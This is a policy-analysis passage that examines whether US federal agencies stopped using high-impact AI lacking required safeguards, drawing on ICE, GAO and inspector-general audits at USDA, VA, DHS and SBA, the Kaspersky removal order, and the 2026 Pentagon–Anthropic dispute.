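By June the department was planning to expand its use of face recognition. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE intended to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face. Two weeks later, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some local officers already had access to the technology, though it is unclear whether they use Mobile Fortify itself or a separate version. ICE would probably not have been preparing to share the technology with police in June if it had been worried in April about having to switch off its own app.

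Public accounts of the department's July 2026 inventory leave open whether Mobile Fortify met the minimum practices by then, which the inventory itself should have settled. The app was not among the four systems that FedScoop found the department had retired, so it was probably still in use. FedScoop also found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard sections for high-impact uses, so ICE probably updated its answers for the app. It is unclear whether ICE reported the work as complete, because it had also filled in these sections in January, with "in progress".

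Compared with ICE's other high-impact tools, Mobile Fortify's survival suggests that missing safeguards did not decide which systems stopped.

| ICE tool | Safeguards in January 2026 | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Score | Marked complete, inapplicable or precluded | Retired |
| Résumé screener | Several in progress | Retired |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis | All in progress | Changed from deployed to pilot |
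| Mobile Fortify | All in progress | Not among the retired systems |

If ICE had followed the halt clause, Hurricane Score should have been the least likely of the four systems to be shut down, yet ICE retired it and apparently kept Mobile Fortify. ICE may have finished Mobile Fortify's safeguards in the meantime, and four systems are too few to establish a pattern. But the outcomes seem to match how much ICE wanted each tool more closely than they match the tool's paperwork.

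## What the Government Accountability Office found

Most of the evidence about these systems comes from the agencies that run them, but GAO, as an outside auditor, can check it against internal records. GAO has examined federal AI repeatedly since 2023 and found many errors in the agencies' inventories, including the IRS's omission of law enforcement tools. But it does not appear to have tested whether any agency stopped using AI that lacked the required safeguards.

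### How GAO works

GAO usually audits AI at the request of Congress, though it can also start an audit on its own. Its auditors read an agency's policies and internal records, interview officials, and compare what they find with the law and OMB's guidance. The agency can comment on a draft before GAO publishes its recommendations. GAO lists each recommendation on its website as open until it confirms that the agency has acted.

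GAO can't order an agency to act, but its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to Vought, points out that Congress can hold hearings, withhold money or write a recommendation into law. A House bill would require the Small Business Administration to carry out GAO's advice on AI. In October 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider directing the Defense Department to act on earlier AI recommendations.

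Agencies eventually follow most of GAO's advice. By GAO's count in January 2026, they had carried out 77% of the recommendations it made five years earlier. OMB had carried out only 50%, and 176 recommendations to it were still open in June. GAO asked OMB Director Russell Vought to concentrate on fraud, improper payments and a list of federal programs. AI was not among these priorities.

GAO also depends on agencies to cooperate. According to GAO, officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet its auditors for a September 2025 report on AI requirements, though the science office sent written comments. Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reported that four agencies gave GAO incomplete information for another audit, and that VA and the Small Business Administration did not engage with it. VA has almost half of the government's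 high-impact AI uses, so an audit of the halt clause would be much weaker without its help. VA did cooperate with GAO's review of AI purchases, so it might well cooperate again.

GAO's main reports on federal AI since 2023 cover a wide range of subjects:

| Report | What GAO examined | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Inventories and AI plans at 23 civilian agencies | 35, with mixed responses |
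| July 2025 | Generative AI at 12 agencies | None |
| September 2025 | 94 government-wide AI requirements | None |
| March 2026 | The tax agency's AI and its inventory | 8, all accepted |
| March 2026 | Privacy in OMB's AI guidance | 2, no comments from OMB |
| April 2026 | 13 AI purchases at four agencies | 4, all accepted |
| May 2026 | AI at the Small Business Administration | 1, accepted |
| October 2026 | The Defense Department's approach to responsible AI | At least 2, and a request to Congress |

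### Plans to fix or retire AI

In its December 2023 review, GAO came closest to addressing whether orders to halt noncompliant AI are enforced. A 2020 executive order had required agencies to plan how to fix or retire AI that was inconsistent with the order, and GAO recommended that ten agencies write or finish their plans. The ten included Homeland Security, Health and Human Services and the Treasury. EPA and NASA had plans but had not finished or approved them.

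GAO checked whether agencies had the plans, not whether they followed them. An agency could have a good plan and still run AI that violated the order, or shut down a noncompliant system without writing a plan.

The agencies' replies in 2024 were mostly promises. The Interior Department said it would develop a process that covered retiring noncompliant AI. EPA said it had put a new governance plan into effect but sent GAO no supporting documents. Health and Human Services sent no update. All ten recommendations were still open in July 2025. By then, OMB had issued one halt clause and replaced it with another. Some agencies may have concentrated on OMB's newer rules instead, so an open recommendation doesn't prove that an agency did nothing.

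Of the 23 agencies in the same review, 20 reported using or planning to use AI, and GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of those 20 agencies' AI inventories. Some entries didn't give the system's stage of development, so a reader couldn't tell whether it was in use. Two inventories included software that the agencies later decided was not AI.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. At its latest published count, in July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of them, leaving 31 open. One more may have been closed since then, because GAO found in February 2026 that Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information.

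Few agencies rejected the GAO's recommendations outright. Ten agreed with theirs, three agreed in part and four took no position. The White House science office rejected the only recommendation it received, which was to tell agencies whether they had to follow an OMB memorandum on regulating AI.

OMB accepted GAO's recommendation to issue guidance for agencies but rejected another to publish a schedule for that guidance, arguing that President Biden's October 2023 executive order had superseded that recommendation. GAO kept the recommendation, then closed it in July 2024 because the order had satisfied it. The two offices seem to have disagreed mainly about whether the recommendation was still needed, rather than about what OMB needed to do.

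### AI missing from the inventories

For its March 2026 report on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), GAO looked for AI that the agency had failed to list. The auditors checked the entries for missing fields and inconsistent dates, then read other documents and interviewed the officials responsible for systems that seemed to be missing.

The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025. GAO found problems in 62 entries. Nearly 10% of the uses had no recorded status or stage of development, which makes it hard to know whether there was a running system to switch off.

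More seriously, the inventory omitted several contractor-supplied AI tools that the IRS's criminal investigators used to gather online information and build criminal cases. The investigators told GAO that OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools. They also said they might have left out some uses to avoid revealing them to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven to the inventory.

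Secrecy is a weak reason to leave a tool out of an internal inventory, because the IRS already withheld many sensitive uses from its public list. GAO suggested giving each law enforcement tool a brief entry in the internal inventory and keeping the details in a separate restricted list.

The IRS had also omitted from its inventory AI that the contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, partly through biometrics. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. There may be more such omissions, because by May 2025 the IRS had not searched its existing contracts for AI. It had recently bought contract software, which was listed in the inventory, with an AI search function that could have helped.

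The GAO reported in May 2026 that the Small Business Administration did not publish an inventory until 12 March 2026, more than five years after the 2020 executive order. Officials believed that the agency had nothing to report for 2021 through 2023, but they had not asked anyone outside the chief information officer's office.

In fact the agency had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to assess the fraud risk of applications for pandemic loan forgiveness and automatically clear those with low risk. The tool would probably count as high-impact under the current rules, because its output alone could settle part of a decision about someone's loan. The agency has since discontinued it.

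In 2024 the agency compiled an internal list of 21 AI uses and promised to publish an inventory by December, but never did. Officials couldn't tell GAO why, or whether they had sent the inventory to OMB, because nobody had documented the decisions and the responsible staff had left. The agency accepted GAO's recommendation to write proper procedures, but GAO listed the recommendation as open in May 2026.

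#### Why a missing entry matters for the halt clause

M-25-21 covers AI whether or not it is in an inventory, but in practice an agency can't enforce a halt rule on a system it hasn't listed. Someone has to recognize the system as AI before anyone can decide whether it is high-impact, check its safeguards and, if they are missing, switch it off. The IRS officials responsible for the tools missing from the inventory knew that the agency had an AI review process but didn't know it applied to AI from contractors. They would therefore have had no reason to ask whether those tools met the deadline.

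A listed system can also escape attention if its entry covers too much. The IRS developed an AI tool to choose tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose returns for enforcement. All three uses shared one entry. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS could judge the risks of each use, including whether it was high-impact. The IRS disagreed, saying the uses had a similar goal. GAO has the better argument, because a mistake in selecting enforcement audits could cost a taxpayer far more than a mistake in a research sample.

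The IRS's AI governance team, which was supposed to catch such problems, lost more than three-quarters of its employees and contractors in early 2025 and suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries. In March 2025 the agency also suspended its central reviews of AI uses in response to changing federal guidance. A new policy in February 2026 brought back an expert panel to review high-impact uses, about two months before OMB's deadline.

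These findings come from two agencies, so they can't show how much high-impact AI is missing across the government. For its July 2025 report, GAO judged 11 agencies' inventories reliable enough for "a general overview" of the number and type of AI uses. An enforcement audit would need a much higher standard, because a list that is 95% complete gives a good overview but could still omit the riskiest systems.

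### Why agencies stopped using AI

GAO's reports give more reasons for stopping AI than the inventories do, and none of the stated reasons is a missing safeguard.

The IRS usually stopped using AI tools because of staffing, money or changing plans. By June 2025 it had permanently retired nine AI uses and paused 14. A team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff and paused or suspended its support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. The IRS retired two tools that extracted data from paper tax forms and two that helped modernize old computer code, after pausing its modernization work to reassess it. It canceled the contract for a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for the tool, according to GAO. These decisions came well before the April 2026 deadline, so they show how the IRS normally drops AI but don't rule out later enforcement.

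The Small Business Administration went further and paused all its AI in March 2025 to check its uses against recent executive orders and the priorities of its new technology leadership. By then, all 21 uses on its list were paused or decommissioned, or had never gone into service. The pause was still in effect in April 2026, except for seven projects at or before the pilot stage.

This is the broadest halt GAO describes, and shows that an agency can stop using AI quickly if its leaders want to. But it was a blanket policy review, and the agency hadn't found that particular systems lacked safeguards. It also began before OMB issued M-25-21.

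GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which reviewed 13 AI purchases, describes three more retired AI systems. In January 2023, VA dropped SoKat, a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. Officials had concluded that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost, and it never went into production.

By February 2026, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had retired two more tools, one that assessed disaster damage from aerial images and one that helped draft disaster plans. GAO gives no reason for either retirement and no evidence that the April deadline influenced FEMA, though it might have. FEMA had recently decided to keep using the damage tool's vendor for another 12 months.

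### Weak guidance and contracts

Vague requirements are easier to meet, so they make a halt less likely. In March 2026, GAO examined one area of OMB's guidance, privacy. It convened 12 experts, who identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy when using AI. GAO then compared OMB's guidance with the ten challenges that OMB could reasonably address.

The guidance fully addressed only two: the need for better staff skills and the ability to expand AI use with privacy protections in place. It also didn't specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider. An agency's impact assessment could therefore count as complete even if it discussed privacy in general terms and overlooked, for example, the risk that a system will reveal sensitive information from the data behind it.

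The score of two out of ten measures how well the guidance matched the experts' list, so it doesn't show how well agencies protect privacy. GAO recommended that OMB either update the guidance or help agencies share what works, and OMB sent no comments.

An agency may not have the right under its contract to make a vendor test its product. FEMA bought its disaster-planning tool through an existing contract to meet a deadline. Officials told GAO that the contract gave them no right to require further testing from the vendor to improve the tool.

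The Defense Department had a similar problem with Maven, its system for identifying possible targets in images. Officials said early contracts didn't define requirements clearly enough to hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They have since added performance requirements. The halt clause probably doesn't apply to Maven because it is a military system, but a civilian agency with an equally vague contract would have trouble monitoring a high-impact system.

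Poor contract terms don't fully excuse missing safeguards, because an agency can still test a product by studying its outputs. It can also stop using the product without the vendor's permission, though it may have to keep paying for it. The greater danger is that the agency won't find out that the product performs badly.

### What a test of the halt clause would require

GAO has had little time to test the April 2026 deadline. Its audit of the IRS took almost two years and relied mainly on data from June 2025. The audit of the Small Business Administration ended a month after the deadline, but most of that agency's AI was already paused.

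To test enforcement properly, GAO could ask a department for its list of high-impact uses as of 3 April 2026, the signed and dated approvals for each one, and any waivers it had reported to OMB. GAO could then check system logs to see whether staff kept using a system that had neither complete safeguards nor a waiver. M-25-21 already requires most of this paperwork, so the request should not be unusually burdensome. GAO would also have to search for unlisted systems, as it did at the IRS, because the department could otherwise pass the test by leaving its worst systems off the list.

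GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 calls for monitoring the government's use of AI and hiring AI experts (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). It is unclear whether this work will include checking if agencies switched off noncompliant systems.

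## What inspectors general found

GAO has not tested the halt clause, but one inspector general checked whether a department had its safeguards in place for the April 2026 deadline and found that it did not. Inspectors general are watchdogs inside departments. Their auditors can read internal records and question officials. They can recommend changes but can't order a department to switch anything off.

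Offices of inspector general (OIGs) have published detailed audits of AI at the Departments of Agriculture, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security, and a shorter advisory at the Small Business Administration. The departments accepted nearly every recommendation, but there is no sign that any of them switched off a system in response.

### Agriculture

The Agriculture Department's inspector general published the most direct evidence about the deadline on 12 May 2026, in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*. The auditors worked from July 2025 to March 2026 and covered all 82 AI uses the department listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. The department uses AI for tasks such as estimating crop yields, spotting supply chain risks and making permitting decisions, according to FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*.

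Of the 82 uses, 73 went into service without authorization to operate. Two of the other nine lacked some of the required documents, so only seven had both the authorization and all the documents.

#### The older check that failed

The authorization requirement is much older than the AI rules. A 2014 Department of Agriculture regulation requires authorization for every information system, including cloud services and systems that contractors run. A senior official reviews a file of security documents, can demand changes, and accepts the remaining risk before the system goes into operation. The department then has to monitor the system and keep its documents in a central database.

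Under that regulation, a system without an authorization should never have started, whatever OMB later required of AI. The regulation is also clearer than M-25-21, because it covers all software and doesn't depend on anyone's view of what is a "principal basis" for a decision. It still didn't keep 73 uses from launching, so it would be surprising if the newer and vaguer M-25-21 reliably shut them down.

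The figure may overstate the problem somewhat, because authorizations apply to systems and the auditors counted uses. Some of the 73 uses may have run inside a larger system that had its own authorization. But the auditors didn't find these uses in the central database either, and the department agreed with the finding. A missing authorization means that nobody had formally confirmed that the system was secure, which is a separate question from whether the model is accurate or fair.

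#### No record of which uses were high-impact

The auditors then picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, and asked for the documents showing how the department had classified them. The chief information officer's office had not performed or documented the reviews.

The auditors chose the eight uses for their apparent risk, so the result can't be projected onto the other 74. They also didn't conclude that all eight were high-impact. But a review mattered most for these uses, so it seems unlikely that the department had carefully reviewed the rest.

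The auditors also checked seven requirements of M-25-21:

| Requirement | Due | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a Chief AI Officer | 2 June 2025 | Yes |
| Write a compliance plan | 30 September 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI strategy | 30 September 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an inventory | Every year | Yes |
| Update internal policies for AI | 29 December 2025 | No |
| Write a policy on generative AI | 29 December 2025 | No |
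| Apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI | 3 April 2026 | No |

The department had appointed the official and published the documents, but it had missed the three requirements most likely to change how its staff use AI. Officials told the auditors they had not updated or written any policies. The inspector general blamed the department for putting AI rollout ahead of security and governance.

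The last "no" is somewhat uncertain because the auditors finished their fieldwork shortly before 3 April. But they discussed the results with officials on 23 April, and the department agreed with the finding in writing on 7 May. If the department had met the deadline in the meantime, it could have told the auditors on either date.

This doesn't prove that the department broke the halt clause, which applies only to high-impact uses. Without proper reviews, neither the department nor the auditors had a reliable list of those uses. An agency that hasn't worked out which of its systems are high-impact can miss the deadline without anyone being able to name a system it should have stopped.

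#### What the department promised

None of the inspector general's four recommendations was to switch anything off.

| Recommendation | The department's plan | Promised date |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure that high-impact assessments follow OMB's rules | Require an impact assessment template for every AI use | 30 September 2026 |
| Update policies to cover AI | Review existing policies and revise them where needed | 31 December 2026 |
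| Keep the inventory up to date | Add an AI checklist to all technology purchases | 30 June 2026 |
| Assess risk and decide on authorization before AI enters the network | Review systems when someone adds AI to them | 31 December 2026 |

So the department planned to have a process for deciding which uses were high-impact almost six months after the deadline for stopping noncompliant ones. It is unclear whether the department met the June and September dates.

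The purchasing checklist would let the Chief AI Officer, or a delegate, deny a submission, which is a real check on new AI but not on systems already in use. The authorization plan has a similar gap. Read literally, it covers new systems and systems that already have an authorization, but not the 73 uses running without one. The inspector general accepted the plan but asked for evidence of a process that covers "new and existing systems", so the final version may close the gap.

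There is a reasonable case for fixing these systems while they run, since many are probably harmless and switching off a crop model because of a missing security file could do more harm than good. That case is much weaker for systems that affect someone's benefits or permit, and the department hadn't identified which systems those were.

### The VA chat tools

VA had filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses by April 2026, but its inspector general had meanwhile been examining two chat tools that VA hadn't labeled high-impact. VA built one of them, VA GPT, and the other, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, is a commercial product. VA lets staff enter patient information into both.

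The inspector general began the review in October 2025. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs VA's health care, had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The inspector general thought the problem serious enough to publish an early warning in January, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June.

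#### How clinicians used them

A clinician can give the tool patient information, such as a visit transcript, and an instruction (a prompt) to draft a note. The clinician can then copy the draft into the patient's health record.

VA had no means of measuring how many clinicians used the chat tools for clinical work. The best available numbers come from two internal discussion sites about AI, which had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over the 90 days to 6 January 2026. The two groups may overlap, and some of these users may never have used the chat tools for clinical work.

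The prompts are better evidence. Two employees had built an application for sharing them, which was hosted on a site run by the Chief AI Officer's team. The inspector general's staff read all 135 prompts and classified 79 as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 were for summarizing and six were for other purposes.

Staff chose which prompts to upload, so the collection probably overrepresents enthusiasts. It also doesn't show how often anyone used a given prompt, but it does show that clinical use was more than an occasional experiment. VA's AI leaders could have found this out by looking at their own site.

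#### The same task with a different label

VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. Although M-25-21 exempts many pilots, VA labeled the scribe high-impact and applied the safeguards, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight.

Most of the clinical prompts asked the chat tools to do much the same job, but VA had not labeled the chat tools high-impact, so none of those safeguards was mandatory. Depending on which tool the clinician used, a note in a veteran's record could therefore have come from one that VA had not tested for that purpose.

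The inspector general illustrated the risks with a study by Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical documentation. The model invented material at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the inventions were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. If the 1.5% rate applies to each sentence and the errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has about an 18% chance of containing a major invention. The model also omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major.

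Those rates come from a different setup, so VA's could be better or worse, and clinicians will catch some of the errors. But VA had no comparable figures for its own tools.

VA's safety records would not reveal a problem either. Staff file about 180,000 reports a year in a system for medical errors and close calls. The inspector general searched it for any mention of AI and found none, but staff had not been told to record AI's involvement, the system had no category for it, and VA could not tell which notes AI had drafted. A report about a wrong dose might not mention that the error began in a chatbot's summary.

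#### Why VA put access first

VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that each user was responsible for the results. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text. A clinician who follows a search link can see who wrote the page, but can't distinguish an invented symptom in a drafted medical note from a real one just by looking at it.

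The leaders also said quick access mattered more than safeguards they considered impractical. One cited guidance to minimize bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This fairly reflected part of M-25-21, in which Vought told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and let lower-level officials accept risk. But Vought also required safeguards for AI that affects health and safety, and the leaders gave that requirement too little weight.

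After the January warning, VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz said that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care, according to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*. His statement is relevant to whether the output is a principal basis for a decision, but human oversight alone doesn't settle that question. It also doesn't distinguish the chat tools from the scribe, whose drafts are also meant to support clinicians.

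VA could have listed the drafting of clinical notes as a separate use of Copilot and applied the safeguards only to that, or told staff not to draft notes with it until the testing was finished. Either step would have met the better argument VA could have made, that requiring an impact assessment for every use of Copilot would be excessive because most uses of a general chat tool are harmless.

The inspector general's own staff used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other documents for the report. They checked its output against the originals and explained why that use was not high-impact.

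#### Whether VA restricted clinical use

VHA had apparently not paused the chat tools as of June 2026. The inspector general did not ask it to, either in January or in June. The three June recommendations were that VHA define which clinical uses are permissible, evaluate whether to extend the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and cover AI risks in its patient safety programs.

VHA agreed with the second and third recommendations, agreed "in principle" with the first, and set a target date of April 2027 for all three. The guidance it promised would require performance tests, impact assessments, monitoring and training, with penalties for inappropriate use. These requirements overlap heavily with the minimum practices. If the clinical use of the chat tools was high-impact all along, VA planned to have the safeguards ready a year after the deadline for either having them in place or stopping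 that use.

VA made some changes sooner. Its AI leaders brought the department's patient safety center into their meetings, and the center planned to add an AI category to the error-reporting system. Before the warning, the center's AI lead had managed to get only one meeting about AI with the health administration's digital office.

Meanwhile, VA was expanding what the tools could do. It switched on web search in Copilot Chat, and the patient safety center supplied material for upcoming releases of other generative AI products. Web search may make the tool safer, since the inspector general had noted that its knowledge was out of date. A pause might have pushed some clinicians toward consumer chatbots, which would be worse for patients' privacy, but there is no sign that VA considered a pause and rejected it for such reasons.

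It is unclear whether VA has restricted clinical use since June.

### Homeland Security

Homeland Security's inspector general released its audit earlier, on 30 January 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. That was two months after the first deadline, while M-24-10's halt clause was still in force.

The auditors credited the department with appointing a Chief AI Officer and issuing AI policies, but found that it had never written a plan to carry out its 2020 AI strategy. They made 20 recommendations, and officials agreed with the findings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

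Several of the problems concerned the offices that were supposed to catch unlawful or harmful uses. The privacy office had no formal process for deciding which systems needed a compliance review or for ensuring that reviews were completed, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. An internal check in 2024 found several incomplete reviews, including some of generative AI tools. The civil rights office had drafted a framework for assessing AI risks but hadn't finished it, and both offices were short of resources.

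The inventory was also unreliable. Besides the 66 uses that the department at first left out, the auditors found 13 that it had documented at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

The most important finding for the halt clause is probably that the department had "limited evidence" that its AI use was consistent with federal requirements, because it had no formal process for validating what its agencies reported. Six weeks earlier, the department had told the public that 24 of its 29 operating rights- or safety-impacting uses met the minimum practices. The audit doesn't disprove that claim. The auditors may have done most of their work before Hysen's compliance review ended, and that review included some real testing, such as the bias check on Hurricane Score. But the audit is a reason to look for evidence beyond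 the department's own statements.

The recommendations covered strategy, training, privacy reviews and better tracking of AI uses. Nextgov/FCW and Biometric Update described no recommendation to stop using a system. It is unclear how many of the 20 recommendations the department has carried out. Its reporting has improved in some respects, since GAO found the required information in the January 2026 inventory. But the inventory listed ICE's translation tool as not yet deployed when officers had been using it for months, the sort of mistake a validation process should catch.

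### The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot

The Small Business Administration's inspector general openly disagreed with managers about whether a system was high-impact. In a management advisory released on 28 September 2026, the office described a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had left the pilot out of its inventory. Bracken reported that the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot and had announced in July that it was expanding its work with the company.

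The inspector general believed that the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. They could be right if investigators treat a flag as a tip and build each case from the loan file. But the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board, so it is hard to see how managers reached that conclusion rigorously. If the loans count as benefits, OMB also presumes that the use is high-impact, and an official should have put the reasons for deciding otherwise in writing.

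Agency officials told GAO that the seven AI uses in the agency's first public inventory, from March 2026, were in early development and "not close to full implementation", according to MeriTalk. That may have been true of those seven, but they didn't include the Palantir pilot, whose contract was already two months old.

The agency agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which included creating a process for collecting all AI uses and improving the one for identifying high-impact uses. None of the reported recommendations would pause the pilot while the agency works out whether the safeguards apply. Even if the inspector general is right about the high-impact label, the safeguards might not apply, because the system may be an exempt pilot. It is unclear whether the Chief AI Officer has certified it as one.

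### How the findings compare with the inventories

In each of these cases, the auditors saw something that a reader of the agency's public statements would have missed.

| Agency | What the agency reported | What its inspector general found |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Four high-impact uses in 2025 | No documented review for any of eight likely candidates from the 2024 inventory |
| Veterans Affairs | Full compliance, with safeguards listed for 90 deployed uses | Two chat tools in clinical use without the high-impact label |
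| Homeland Security | In December 2024, 24 of 29 operating rights- or safety-impacting uses met the minimum practices | Limited evidence that its AI use met federal requirements |
| Small Business Administration | No high-impact uses in April 2026 | A fraud pilot that was missing from the inventory and probably high-impact |

The auditors found no case of these agencies falsely marking a safeguard as complete, and VA's 90 entries could all be accurate. The gaps are mostly in which systems the agencies recognized as risky. Readers can't find these gaps in the safeguard fields, because agencies don't have to fill in those fields for uses they haven't labeled as risky.

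This also makes the low numbers of high-impact uses elsewhere harder to interpret. Agriculture's inventory would not show whether an official had considered and cleared a use without the high-impact label or nobody had looked at it.

These four agencies are a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is, because inspectors general tend to look where they expect trouble and each office asked different questions. The auditors at Agriculture and VA had also finished collecting evidence before 3 April 2026, so they could not check which systems staff were still using the day after.

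### Other departments

The Justice Department's inspector general does not appear to have audited how the department applied the minimum practices to its 114 high-impact uses. But DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Information System Inventory Management* (2026), published in June, examined the more basic question of whether the department knows what software it runs.

The auditors examined the records of 21 operational systems at three parts of the department. Only one record met all the requirements. Many of the faults were minor, but 11 records lacked approved privacy documents. The department regularly checks records only for systems above a certain security threshold, which leaves out more than 60% of systems.

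In 2023, ransomware hit a Marshals Service system that had bypassed the Justice Department's technology rules for over a decade. When the deputy attorney general then ordered every component to certify its list of systems, 10 components found some they had not recorded.

This audit wasn't about AI and didn't include the FBI, so it can't show that any AI system lacked safeguards. But the department builds its AI inventory from what its components report, and components that can lose track of whole systems can probably also miss an AI feature inside one. The department agreed with all five recommendations, which included setting clear standards for the records.

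The Energy Department's inspector general warned in December 2025 that the department had no department-wide framework for governing AI, MeriTalk reported. An earlier audit by the same office, *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), concerned AI in intelligence work, which is exempt from the minimum practices. The Interior Department's inspector general has also published a short report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development* (2025).

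The IRS may have a problem closer to Agriculture's. In September, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn 2026) described a new report that found the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some. The IRS should have completed an impact assessment by April for any high-impact use among those, or stopped it, unless the use had a waiver or was an exempt pilot.

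Two audits now underway could provide more evidence. HHS OIG's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), announced on 2 July, will examine whether the health department governs its AI in line with federal requirements. For the halt clause, the audit would be most useful if it checked why the department labels so few of its uses high-impact. SSA OIG's *Ongoing Audits* lists an audit of the Social Security Administration's use of AI, which the inspector general expects to finish between January and March 2027. That agency had nine high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, few enough for the auditors to check every one.

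## Orders to remove a named product: Kaspersky and Anthropic

Clear cases of an agency stopping a system because the system lacked safeguards are hard to find. One possible reason is that agencies are unable to remove software their staff use every day. Two orders that each named a product offer a test of this explanation. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. In 2026 President Trump told every agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude.

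Both cases suggest that agencies can remove software they use daily, even during a war. But removal took months where the government relied on the product most, and agencies generally switched to another product.

### Kaspersky, 2017

The Department of Homeland Security can issue cybersecurity orders that civilian agencies must follow. It used that power against Kaspersky's products on 13 September 2017, in *Binding Operational Directive 17-01*, because it feared that Russia could use them to spy. Antivirus software can read almost any file on a computer. The department pointed to ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and to Russian laws that could compel the company to help. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy.

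The directive gave each agency three steps:

1. Within 30 days, find out whether it had Kaspersky products and report the answer to Homeland Security.
2. Within 60 days, write a plan to remove them.
3. At 90 days, start removing them unless Homeland Security said otherwise, and report progress every 30 days until they were gone.

Two months later Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official at the department, told a House subcommittee that 96 of 102 agencies had reported. About 15% had found Kaspersky software, so most had nothing to remove.

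Homeland Security relied on agencies' own reports, as OMB does for AI, but agencies had a much simpler question to answer. An agency could search its computers for one company's software, and Homeland Security kept asking until the agency said the software was gone. OMB asks agencies about AI safeguards once a year, on its inventory form.

The directive did not cover national security systems or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Congress went further in a defense law that Trump signed on 12 December 2017, the day agencies had to start removing the software. The law banned the whole government from using Kaspersky products and services starting 1 October 2018. Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the law, and lost. There is little public information about when each agency finished removing the software.

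### Why the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Claude was much harder to remove than an antivirus program. US intelligence and defense agencies had used it since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Defense contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

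Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier any say over lawful military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A senior administration official argued that the two categories had unclear boundaries, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking some of them.

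Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

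On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defense contracts. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

### What the president and the Pentagon ordered

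About an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on social media, directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

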